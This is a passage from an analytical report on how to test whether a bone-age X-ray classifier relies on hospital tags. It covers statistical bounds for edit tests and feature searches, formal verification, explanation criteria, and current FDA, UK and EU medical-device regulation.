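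These inputs are illustrative. None of the medical studies described above measured the sensitivity of a feature search, and the 49% from the photograph benchmark measures something else. The answer also depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior | After a null result, sensitivity 0.5 | After a null result, sensitivity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
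| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If two searches with a sensitivity of 0.5 and independent errors both found nothing, the probability that the classifier relies on the property would fall from 0.2 to about 0.07. Two searches with the same regulariser will often miss the same things, in which case the second adds little evidence.

The prior should be high if nearly every pre-puberty image in the training data has a tag, and low if a masking step removed the tags. A theoretical result gives some support for giving weight to correlations in the training data. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, prove that feedforward networks for tasks with a numerical output always learn some relationship between input and output if one exists. A network that saw only the corner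 of each X-ray would therefore learn something from the tag. But the theorem doesn't establish which relationship a network will learn when the image contains both tags and bones, so it can't be used to calculate the prior.

### Severe testing

When the prior is low, a worthless search can look reassuring. Suppose the prior probability that the classifier uses the tag is 0.02, and the regulariser prevents the search from drawing a tag, so its sensitivity is zero. After the search finds nothing, the probability is still about 0.02, which is low only because the prior was low.

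In *The AI/ML Wars*, Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects to judging a specific claim by the share of true claims in the group it comes from. Her example is the algorithm England used to assign A-level grades when the pandemic prevented exams. It used each school's past results, which lowered the grades of students from less advantaged areas regardless of their own efforts. A developer makes the same kind of argument by saying that a bone-age classifier probably doesn't use tags because few such classifiers do.

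Mayo's alternative is severe testing, in which a claim is supported only by a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. A search with a sensitivity of 0.5 is not a severe test, because a classifier that used the tag would pass it half the time. Mayo notes that if an explanation method had no chance of revealing a bias, its failure to reveal one doesn't support the claim that there is none. She also quotes David Watson's complaint that such methods don't quantify their expected error rates, which makes severe tests impossible.

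The prior still helps developers decide how much testing a classifier needs. But they should report the test's sensitivity separately, so that readers can recognize a weak test even when the prior is low.

### Measuring how often a search misses

To measure sensitivity, a developer can train comparable classifiers with a planted tag, confirm with edit tests that each one relies on it, and run the search on all of them. Suppose the search detects the tag in all 59 of 59 classifiers. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. In general, detecting all n planted tags supports a miss rate below m if

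(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Fewer test cases give much weaker evidence. TextCAVs identified all four secret objects in the 2024 competition, but this result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, even if we treat the four objects as independent cases. A single miss in 59 cases raises the bound to about 8%, and the developer would need 92 detections out of 93 to get it back below 5%. A developer who changes the search after a miss has to start again with new classifiers.

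The analyst also needs to mix in classifiers that ignore the tag, without telling the viewer which ones they are, because a viewer who reported a tag every time would detect all 59. Searching every channel in the last layer of one classifier took 11 days of computing and 102 hours of viewing. Searching 59 would take about 21 months on one computer and about 6,000 hours of viewing, and the classifiers that ignore the tag would add to both.

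The most important assumption is that the planted cases resemble natural ones. Casper and colleagues warn that planted features may be easier to find, and the 5% bound doesn't cover that difference. Suppose one in five natural cases is too weak for the search to find, and the search detects 95% of the rest. Its sensitivity to natural cases is then 0.76, and a null result lowers a prior of 0.2 only to about 0.06, more than four times the 0.014 that the developer would report.

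Developers can reduce this problem by planting tags of different kinds and strengths, for example on all, half or a tenth of the pre-puberty images, and reporting each group's sensitivity separately. Each group needs its own 59 classifiers for a 5% bound. The classifiers should also be trained on different samples of images. If they differ only in their random starting weights, the result may not carry over to another hospital's data.

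### When an edit test changes no decisions

The same calculation applies to patients in an edit test. Suppose a tester pastes the tag onto X-rays from 300 independent patients and no predicted age group changes. If the tag changed 1% of decisions, the chance of seeing no changes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the tag changes less than about 1% of decisions. Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives approximately the same bound. If one decision changes, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

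A test on 300 patients is a severe test of the claim that the tag changes less than 1% of decisions, but not of the claim that it changes less than 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the test would have only a 26% chance of finding even one changed decision.

The patients have to be a random sample of those the classifier will serve. Mayo reports that the econometrician Aris Spanos criticizes machine learning for assuming, without testing, that data are independent and come from a single population. Three X-rays from each of 100 children don't count as 300 independent patients, and if the three always give the same result, the bound is about 3%. The bound also applies only to the whole group. If 30 of 300 children are close to the boundary of pre-puberty, the rate among such children could still be as high as 9.5%.

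Testing one property at a time can miss shortcuts that duplicate each other. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a study of formal explanations, points out that two features can each be irrelevant on their own but critical together. Suppose young children's X-rays have both a tag and a printed border, and having either or both raises the pre-puberty logit by 2. Erasing only one leaves the logit unchanged because the other is still there, but erasing both lowers it by 2. Adding the tag to images with neither would also expose the shortcut, which is another reason to test adding features as well as erasing them.

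### Showing that an effect is small enough

Developers often report that an effect was "not statistically significant", meaning that chance could easily have produced a difference of that size. This doesn't show that the effect is small, because a test on very few patients will usually find no significant effect even if there is a large one. If a nonsignificant result is accepted as evidence of a small effect, developers have an incentive to run small tests.

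Equivalence testing puts the burden the other way round. The developer fixes in advance the largest effect that would be tolerable, then has to show that the real effect lies below it. A common way to do this is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the effect and check that all of it lies within the limits. This leaves a 5% risk of error at each end. Suppose the tolerable limit is an average change of 0.02 in the probability of pre-puberty, in either direction, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.10:

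| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 25 | 2,500 |
| Average change | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.004 to 0.064 | 0.002 to 0.008 |
| Significantly different from zero? | No | Yes |
| Shown to be within the limit? | No | Yes |

Equivalence testing is more sensible here than looking only for significant effects, which would lead the developer to clear the classifier after the small test and reject it after the large one. The large test shows that the effect is real but tolerable, while the small test leaves open an effect three times the limit. Because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, the developer also needs a limit on the share of decisions that change. The developer can use the 300-patient test to check that share if they chose the 1% limit beforehand.

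Enkhbayar's study compared each of the 512 features with a statistical decoy that had similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to sentiment. It selected the 129 features that beat their decoys by a wide enough margin to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%. Enkhbayar concluded that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. But the procedure doesn't limit how many relevant features it misses, so a null result for a feature doesn't show that it is irrelevant.

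### Can a proof replace the test?

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network behaves in a stated way for every input in a defined set. For a classifier, the usual claim is that the logit of the current class c stays above all the others:

min over i ≠ c of [ z_c(x′) − z_i(x′) ] > 0 for every x′ in the set

The set might contain every version of one X-ray with a tag of any brightness in the corner. The verifier calculates limits on the activations in each layer, working forward to the logits, instead of trying these images one by one.

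The network with two activations shows why the method of calculating limits matters. Let t be the brightness of the tag, from 0 to 1, and let h₁ = 1 + t and h₂ = 1 − t. The network's answer depends on their sum, which is always 2. A verifier that tracks only ranges finds that h₁ is between 1 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so the sum could be anywhere from 1 to 3. If the answer changes when the sum is below 1.5, this verifier can't prove that the tag has no effect. A verifier that keeps the formulas can add them, cancel t and complete the proof.

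Leading verifiers use linear formulas as upper and lower limits. If the limits are too loose, they split the problem into cases, according to whether a given ReLU is active, and try again. The number of cases can double with each split, so verifiers stop after a set time. Boumazouza and colleagues explain that a proof based on such limits is sound but conservative. Failure to find a proof doesn't show that the classifier relies on the tag, so it is another kind of null result.

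*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports what current tools can prove. For each kind of network, the table gives the results of the tool that settled the most claims.

| Network | Parameters | Allowed changes to an image | Claims proved | Claims disproved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | Limited changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
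| ResNet for small photographs | 3.6 million | Slight changes to pixels | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Digit classifier joined to an image generator | 0.3–0.9 million | Slanting the digit | 64 | 8 | 0 |

VGG16 has more than five times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so size alone no longer rules out verification. But each proof covers small changes to a single photograph, and the camera movements were tiny, in one example a hundredth of a millimetre. Difficulty depends more on how many units can switch on or off within the set of inputs being checked than on how many parameters the network has. Networks trained to be easier to verify can also be less accurate. Two networks trained to withstand larger pixel changes classified only about 57% of small photographs correctly.

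The work on the digit classifier comes closest to a proof about a named property. The researchers joined the classifier to a generator that slants a digit by different amounts, so a proof covers every slanted version within a chosen range. A similar proof could cover every brightness and position of the tag on one X-ray. It would be stronger than an edit test, which tries only some of those combinations.

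A verifier can also prove that certain pixels don't matter, whatever values they take within set limits. In *VeriX* (2022), explanations based on such proofs could leave out pixels outside the sign for a traffic-sign classifier. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) sorts pixels into those that provably can't change the answer, those for which the verifier finds a change that alters it, and those the verifier can't resolve. For a digit classifier with 230,000 activations, an average of 327 of 784 pixels could provably vary together by up to a quarter of the brightness range without changing the answer. Another 249 remained unresolved. This took about 74 minutes per image, and an older kind of explanation took more than seven hours per image on small colour photographs.

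If a developer proves that no change to the corner of an X-ray, within set limits, alters the classifier's answer, then no tag that could appear there within those limits would alter it. If the proof fails because some pattern of noise changes the answer, the classifier may still ignore real tags. Proving that it ignores the tag on every hand X-ray would also require a mathematical definition of a hand X-ray, which nobody has. The competition proofs that cover a whole input space are for control networks with two to six inputs.

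Properties such as scanner type are hard to specify. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues, 2023) proposes extracting named features from a network's activations and using them to state requirements that a verifier could check. A proof would then depend on how well the extracted feature matches the real property.

The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs of their positive results.

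*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) argues that measuring how often realistic changes affect a classifier is more practical than guaranteeing its behaviour in the worst case. The two approaches can be combined. A developer could prove for each of 300 randomly chosen patients that no tag in a defined set changes the classifier's answer. The statistical bound would then imply that at most about 1% of other patients could have an X-ray on which a tag in the set changes the answer.

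### The result holds for one set of weights

Networks that perform equally well may use different features. If every pre-puberty image in the training and test sets has a tag, one network can identify the group from the bones and another from the tag, and both can be perfectly accurate. Training may produce either one, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the images. So an edit test that finds no reliance on the tag in the first network provides no evidence about the second, even if the developer trained both with the same program on the same data.

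Chatterjee and Sudijono link a related kind of non-uniqueness to neural networks' ability to learn. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different functions. Neural networks aren't identifiable, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that smooth models that meet certain identifiability conditions will fail to detect a real relationship in some datasets, and will instead predict the same value for every input. Swapping units doesn't affect an edit test, because the function stays the same, but it can invalidate a search report that lists units by number.

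A developer who retrains the classifier, even to fix an unrelated fault, has to repeat the test on the new weights. To make a claim about the training method, the developer could retrain the classifier 59 times and test each result. If none of the 59 relies on the tag, and the edit test is sensitive enough to make each finding reliable, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of classifiers trained this way would rely on it.

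## What do medical device regulators ask for now?

As of December 2026, no general rule in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires a manufacturer to test whether an imaging classifier relies on a named property, such as a hospital tag. Some binding US rules come close by requiring separate results for different groups of patients or images. Regulations and final orders bind manufacturers, but much of what regulators publish is guidance, which is not binding even when finalised.

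### Clearance in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most imaging software through the 510(k) process. Before selling a device, the manufacturer must show that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the predicate for an AI device does not have to use AI.

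Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025. In September 2026, the company Visiana announced an FDA clearance close to the tag example, for BoneXpert, which uses machine learning to determine bone age from hand X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *Pediatric Bone Imaging Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026) describes it as supporting radiologists who assess patients aged 2 to 21.

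A regulator that clears a bone-age program has found it equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. This doesn't establish that the program ignores hospital tags. Comparing the two devices' accuracy may not reveal a shortcut if the test images contain the shortcut too.

A manufacturer whose device has no predicate can ask FDA to create a new category for it through De Novo classification. FDA then sets special controls, which apply to every later device of the same type. PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains that a device that doesn't comply with these controls falls into class III, the most strictly regulated class.

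The special controls for radiology software that both detects and diagnoses suspicious findings are a final, binding rule (21 CFR 892.2090), and they come fairly close to requiring a test for shortcuts. The manufacturer has to describe the algorithm and its limitations and measure how well the software performs without a doctor's help. The test set must represent typical patients and contain enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each one. The rule's examples include groups defined by clinically relevant confounders and by how the images were acquired. (A confounder is a factor linked to both the image and the diagnosis, which can make a classifier look better than it is.)

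A manufacturer may therefore have to report separate results for different scanners. But those results come from different patients, so comparing them can exaggerate how much the classifier relies on a property, as happened in Nauta and colleagues' skin cancer study.

FDA has continued to publish binding rules for particular types of device. The Federal Register's order *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) took effect on 17 June. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two more orders, for software that predicts how tissue will respond to ablation and software that analyses capsule endoscopy images. All three codify classifications that FDA first applied in 2023.

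### The petition to exempt radiology AI

In October 2025, FDA received a petition to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The petition came from Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company based in Sydney. FDA named the four types in its official notice:

| Type of software | What it does | US regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer | Assesses a finding that the user has identified | 21 CFR 892.2060 |
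| Medical image analyzers | Draw attention to possible abnormalities | 21 CFR 892.2070 |
| Triage and notification software | Alerts doctors to possible urgent findings | 21 CFR 892.2080 |
| Detection and diagnosis software | Finds possible abnormalities and assesses them | 21 CFR 892.2090 |

The exemption was meant for manufacturers that already had clearance for a related device. They would have had to monitor their products after launch, give users information and training, and keep following existing quality rules. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai says it wanted to give doctors fuller diagnostic support sooner, without reducing safeguards.

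FDA denied the exemption in a letter of 1 April 2026, 161 days after the petition. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after launch. PolicyRisk's *FDA Mulls Skipping Approvals for Radiology AI Aids* explains that the law would have granted the exemption automatically if FDA had not responded within 180 days.

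According to Carey, FDA did not accept that a manufacturer with one clearance could be trusted to test its next device properly. The agency had looked at every device cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put all of these applications on hold during review, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had authorisation for similar software. This is good evidence that experienced manufacturers still submit inadequate tests, though it covers only one product code and doesn't show how often the problem was a shortcut.

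Harrison.ai's petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a device less safe or effective. FDA replied that the true diagnosis may not be available before a wrong output harms the patient. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often can't tell whether an alert is correct without a biopsy. A shortcut could be even harder to notice, because the classifier may give the right answer for most patients and the radiologist can't see which properties of the image it used.

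The refusal became final on 17 September 2026. *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes a final order, already in effect, that keeps all four types under 510(k) review. FDA concluded that neither the petition nor the public comments had shown this review to be unnecessary. The order is binding, but it does not determine which tests manufacturers have to run.

The order also affects updates. 康 points out that manufacturers can't send clinically significant changes to hospitals as routine software updates, and must decide whether each change needs a new application. The FDA suggested that manufacturers use a predetermined change control plan, in which the agency approves certain future changes in advance. Under such a plan, a manufacturer could retrain a classifier without applying again, but would need to repeat any edit test on the new version.

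### The 2025 draft guidance

FDA published its main recommendations for AI devices as draft guidance on 7 January 2025. The guidance was still a draft on 1 October 2026, when the agency listed finalising it among its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the list was open for comment until 30 November. The final guidance would represent FDA's current thinking but would not be binding, so manufacturers could still use another approach that met the legal requirements.

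In the draft, FDA warns that a model can learn shortcuts during training by recognising features of particular scanners, clinical sites or patient groups that have little to do with disease. Its examples include a dataset in which every diseased patient was imaged with the same instrument and a set of skin photographs in which the melanomas appear with a ruler. The agency adds that such correlations are particularly hard to find when the test data contain them too.

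FDA's main remedy is independent test data. In general, it recommends testing on data from clinical sites that did not supply the training data and keeping the test data away from the developers. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The manufacturer should also show that the data represent the patients and equipment the device will encounter, and should justify any use of foreign data.

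Another recommendation is that developers process test images only in ways that match the device's real use. If a bone-age classifier will receive X-rays with visible tags, the developer should not erase the tags before testing it. Otherwise, the test could make the classifier look safer than it will be in a hospital.

FDA also recommends separate results for subgroups defined by characteristics such as age, sex, disease severity, equipment and clinical site. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient but be prepared to spend*, a legal summary, notes that the manufacturer should plan these analyses in advance. An analysis by tag would fit this approach, but would work only if someone had recorded which images had tags and if tags and age groups varied independently. If 118 of the 120 pre-puberty X-rays in a test set had a tag, the analyst would have only two images for estimating accuracy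 on untagged ones.

Manufacturers in the United States have no general duty to test whether a classifier relies on a named property. The binding rules for some devices require results for groups that may differ in the property, and the draft recommends similar analyses more widely. The draft's sections on data management and model development do not recommend an edit test, but FDA can ask for more information during a review, so a reviewer who suspected that a classifier relied on a tag could request an edit test.

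FDA's draft recommends describing the network's architecture, features and parameters, the training method and any pretrained network the developer used, in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model. This information shows how the developer built the network, but not whether its output depends on the tag. The same sections of the draft do not recommend activation maximisation, concept vectors or any other method for finding what units respond to.

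Manufacturers may choose to submit evidence from inside the network, but these sections don't state how much weight a reviewer would give it. FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss new validation methods early through its Q-Submission Program, which gives them feedback before they apply. FDA also recommends that manufacturers fully explain how they generated any synthetic data and why the data suit their purpose. This recommendation might apply to an edit test, but the draft defines synthetic data as artificially created and without real information about individuals, so a real X-ray with a pasted tag doesn't clearly qualify.

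Test results for one version of a network may not apply to another. Under the draft, the manufacturer should also identify any differences between the version it tested and the version it releases, and assess how they could affect safety and effectiveness. This is partly to prevent developers from adjusting the model after seeing the test results.

### FDA's work on generative AI

On 18 August, the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). It asked for comments on assessing risks, evaluating devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards. A discussion paper comes before draft guidance and imposes no duties. Taylor reports that the FDA now plans to publish draft guidance on the subject in fiscal year 2027.

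Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, whereas the bone-age classifier chooses among five fixed groups, so rules for generative devices would probably not apply to it. Those rules could apply to a program that writes a report about the same X-ray.

### The United Kingdom

The binding law for medical devices in Great Britain is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended. It requires manufacturers to validate software according to the state of the art, taking risk management into account. This general duty does not mention shortcuts or evidence from inside a neural network. A manufacturer that identified the tag as a risk would have to address it, but the regulations do not prescribe an edit test.

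The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has explored explanations of AI through its AI Airlock, a programme in which regulators and companies examine real products together. It held an online workshop on 18 March 2025 with experts from the health service, industry, universities and government, and published the findings in October. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* states explicitly that it is not a formal policy position.

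The participants used OncoFlow, a system that supports decisions about cancer treatment, as their case study. One part of it extracts information from patients' records, using large language models and fixed rules, and another matches patients with treatments. In small groups, the participants discussed three ways to explain such a system:

| Method | What the user receives | Main points raised |
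|---|---|---|
| Explainability statement | A written description of how the system makes decisions | Current statements often lack detail; a standard template would help |
| Model reasoning | The steps from the patient's data to the recommendation | Useful to doctors, but it must make missing information clear |
| Quantitative methods | Numbers or charts showing which inputs mattered most | The methods are complex and need explanations of their own |

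The quantitative methods included SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. In the OncoFlow example, it showed how changes in the wording of clinical reports affected the information the system extracted. This is closer to a test of reliance than a written statement is, because it concerns how the input affects the output. But participants worried about the reliability of such methods, and noted that SHAP and the similar technique LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining.

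Some participants suggested comparing several methods, since agreement might indicate that they are reliable. They also saw value in checking whether explanations match what doctors consider plausible. Both checks could mislead an auditor looking for shortcuts, because methods with the same weakness can agree, and a doctor may find an accurate explanation implausible if it highlights a tag.

The workshop also considered global explanations more useful for regulators than local ones. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across all its predictions, while a local one concerns a single patient. A claim that a classifier ignores tags is global, so even many reassuring explanations for individual patients would not establish it.

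The participants recommended that the MHRA consider separate criteria for different users, such as doctors, patients and regulators. The exercise collected expert opinions and did not measure how often any method detected a known fault. It used a system built largely on language models, so its findings may not apply to an image classifier.

In the UK, evidence from inside a network is therefore welcome in principle but not required. The workshop report mentions a technical standard, BS/AAMI 34971:2023, under which a manufacturer that can't fully explain an opaque system should justify this and reduce the resulting risks. A manufacturer could presumably do so with good tests of the system's outputs. MHRA says the workshop's findings will inform its own strategy and the work of the National AI Commission, which is meant to help develop rules for AI in healthcare.

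### The European Union

Two binding laws cover an imaging classifier in the European Union. One, the Medical Device Regulation, has applied since May 2021. Its classification rules generally put software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. For these classes, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale.

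The Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to manage risks, provide clinical evidence and validate the software according to the state of the art. The device must also perform reliably for its intended purpose. As in the UK, a manufacturer might need to test for the tag to meet these general duties, but the Regulation doesn't mention such a test or evidence from inside a neural network.

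The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. A bone-age classifier in class IIa would therefore be high-risk. The notified body would check the AI requirements as part of the medical device assessment, so the manufacturer would not need two certificates. The manufacturer could also keep a single set of technical documents for both laws.

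The requirement most relevant to shortcuts is that the manufacturer must examine its training and test data for biases likely to affect health or safety, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. A tag that appears only on pre-puberty X-rays could count as such a bias. The manufacturer might mask the tags or collect more varied images, but the Act doesn't specify that it must then test whether the trained classifier relies on the tags. A separate requirement for accuracy and robustness doesn't specify an edit test either.

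The Act goes further than the Medical Device Regulation on access to the network. The manufacturer has to document the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it was designed to optimise. If the notified body has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking compliance, it can request access to the trained model, including its parameters. It could then run a feature search or measure concept vectors itself, though the Act doesn't require a particular method.

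The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these requirements for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because technical standards were not ready. These standards are supposed to turn general duties, such as robustness, into specific tests. Under either date, a bone-age classifier in December 2026 is subject to the Medical Device Regulation but not yet to these requirements.

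The Commission proposed a larger change in December 2025, as part of a revision of the Medical Device Regulation. Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Instead, the Commission would take them into account when writing more detailed rules under the Medical Device Regulation. Those rules would determine whether a manufacturer had to examine its data for bias or give a notified body access to its network.

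## What evidence should support a claim that an imaging model ignores a property?

Existing rules do not specify what a manufacturer should show before a regulator accepts that a bone-age classifier ignores hospital tags. Researchers and legal scholars disagree about whether the evidence should include an explanation of how the system reaches its answers. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the two sides the Validation View and the Explanation View. On the first, a doctor may rely on a system that has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and devices. On the second, the doctor also needs to know why the system gave its answer.

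### The case for relying on performance

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue against making explanations a condition of sale. They mainly criticize explanations from a second, simpler model trained to imitate the first. The imitation is never perfect, and the second model may reach its outputs differently from the first, so doctors who rely on it may gain only what they call "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation. And if regulators approved only systems that simple models could imitate well, they might exclude the most accurate ones. Babic and colleagues want regulators to assess how a device performs when used by its intended users, with well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices.

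Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing exactly how they work. He imagines an AI tool that has done well on diverse patients and on data unlike its training data. Patients do better with it than with an average doctor, and its developer has agreed to extra audits if performance slips. An analysis of which inputs mattered then gives bizarre results. Da Silva would keep the tool on sale and treat the results as a reason for closer scrutiny, since withdrawing it would harm patients. By the same reasoning, if a feature search produced a picture of a tag, that would be a reason to run an edit test, but not to withdraw the classifier.

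### The case for explanations as well

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that clinical trials have serious gaps too. Trials often enrol unrepresentative patients, differ from ordinary practice and go out of date. They are also slow and expensive, so it helps if an explanation exposes an implausible model before a trial starts. Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison with drugs, because medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because hospitals want to control how the machines can fail. They also think thorough evaluation should be the default for any system, with or without explanations.

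Holm's own argument concerns patients. He borrows an example in which an AI system recommends a double mastectomy. Telling the patient that the system is accurate doesn't give her the reasons she needs to weigh surgery against other treatments. That is a good argument for explaining treatment recommendations, but it has little bearing on the tag. A regulator needs to know how the classifier behaves across many children, and an explanation that satisfied one family wouldn't show this.

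The two sides are closer on auditing than they first appear. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use explanations to generate testable hypotheses, and Da Silva accepts that explanation tools can help auditors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, another critic of explanations for doctors, wants auditors to use them to find flaws and biases. Cinà and colleagues, on the other side, concede that when a heat map highlights part of an image, nobody can be sure what the network recognised there.

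### Will the trial include the conditions in which the shortcut breaks?

The main remaining disagreement is about whether trials will include these conditions. Suppose a trial includes 2,000 children at hospitals that tag nearly all pre-puberty X-rays and hardly any others, so the tag correctly shows whether a child is pre-pubertal in 99% of cases. A classifier that relied only on the tag would misclassify only 20 children. If a hospital later started tagging every X-ray, the same classifier would label every child there pre-pubertal.

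Randomising the trial would not solve this, because randomisation determines which children's doctors use the classifier, not which X-rays have tags. Cinà and colleagues suggest that explanations could show researchers which variables to balance between the two arms of a trial. But even if both arms had the same share of tagged X-rays, tags would still correlate with young bones within each arm.

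A validation trial across hospitals with different tagging habits would expose the fault, but researchers can choose such hospitals deliberately only if they already suspect the tag. Otherwise they have to hope that a diverse sample happens to include enough of them.

We think the Validation View is mostly right for properties that someone has already named, provided that validation includes edit tests. An edit test measures what the classifier does and doesn't require an explanation of how the classifier works. Babic and colleagues propose letting users request outputs for variations of an input, which is close to an edit test. The case for looking inside the network is stronger for properties that nobody has named.

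### Criteria for judging an explanation

If a developer submits explanations, a regulator needs some way to judge them. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, June 2025) proposes four criteria for evaluating explanations in AI-enabled medical devices. All four researchers work at the FDA, but the framework is a research proposal, not agency guidance.

| Criterion | Question | Example of a test |
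|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do similar images get similar explanations? | Rotate the image or add noise, then compare |
| Plausibility | Does the explanation agree with expert knowledge? | Compare the highlighted area with the known lesion |
| Fidelity | Does the explanation reflect what the network uses? | Scramble the network's weights and see whether the explanation changes |
| Usefulness | Does the explanation help doctors with their task? | Compare doctors' results with and without it |

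Lago and colleagues tried the first three on two heat-map methods, using 150 artificial mammograms, half with a lesion. The heat maps changed noticeably with the image's radiation dose and rotation, even when the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM did better than the other method on both plausibility and fidelity.

Lago and colleagues recommend testing the criteria in the order shown, so that doctors spend time only on explanations that have passed the first three. This order makes more sense for choosing explanations for doctors than for finding shortcuts. They describe, for example, a heat map that highlights patient information in the background of an image. It would score badly on plausibility even if the classifier used that information, so an auditor who followed the order could discard the explanation that exposed the shortcut. An auditor should instead test a method's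 plausibility on networks known to be sound. If a faithful method then gives an implausible explanation of the network under investigation, the problem may be in the network.

Lago and colleagues leave the framework's pass marks to be set for each application. None of the four criteria measures how often a method misses a shortcut, so a regulator would still need to know the method's sensitivity.

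### What regulators need from an explanation

Different people need different explanations. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, approach the question from safety engineering. A patient who wants to challenge a decision needs an explanation of that decision. A regulator considering approval needs to understand, before anyone uses the model, how it works as a whole and how the developer chose and prepared the data.

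McDermid and colleagues trained two networks to predict when intensive-care patients were ready to come off a ventilator. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 86.5% and 87.1%. According to an attribution method, the first network gave almost no weight to age and gender, while the second gave them more. That difference would give a regulator a reason to ask how the second network affects different groups, which the accuracy figures alone would not. McDermid and colleagues warn that the low weights don't prove that the first network is less biased. Reliance on age is also easier to test here than in an X-ray classifier, because age was a separate input that a tester could change.

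One proposal is to include explanations in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe. Explanations can support some of the steps, but the developer still has to justify its own decisions, such as the choice of training data.

### An evidence file for the hospital tag

An assurance case for the tag could contain the seven items below. We put this list together ourselves rather than taking it from an existing standard, and its numbers are only examples.

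| Item | Alternative explanation it helps to exclude | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim, fixed in advance | The developer chose a definition to suit the results | Clinicians' time |
| Audit of training and test data | Good accuracy came from tags, not bones | Recording which X-rays have tags |
| Edit tests | The classifier uses the tag, but ordinary test images hide this | Making and checking edits to about 600 X-rays |
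| Accuracy where the link is broken | Real tags affect the classifier differently from edited ones | Finding about 140 X-rays of each rare kind |
| Feature search with measured sensitivity | The classifier uses a version of the tag that nobody edited | Training at least 59 classifiers with planted tags, then searching them all |
| Record of testers and their access | The developer reported only favourable results | Outside testers' fees and access to confidential material |
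| Plan for repeating tests | The results describe an older version | New tests after each update |

The claim might read, "For version 3 of the classifier, used on children aged 2 to 17 at the listed hospitals, adding or removing a hospital tag outside the hand changes the predicted age group for fewer than 1% of children, and for fewer than 5% of those near the boundary of pre-puberty." A clinician should justify both limits based on how a wrong age group would affect a child's treatment.

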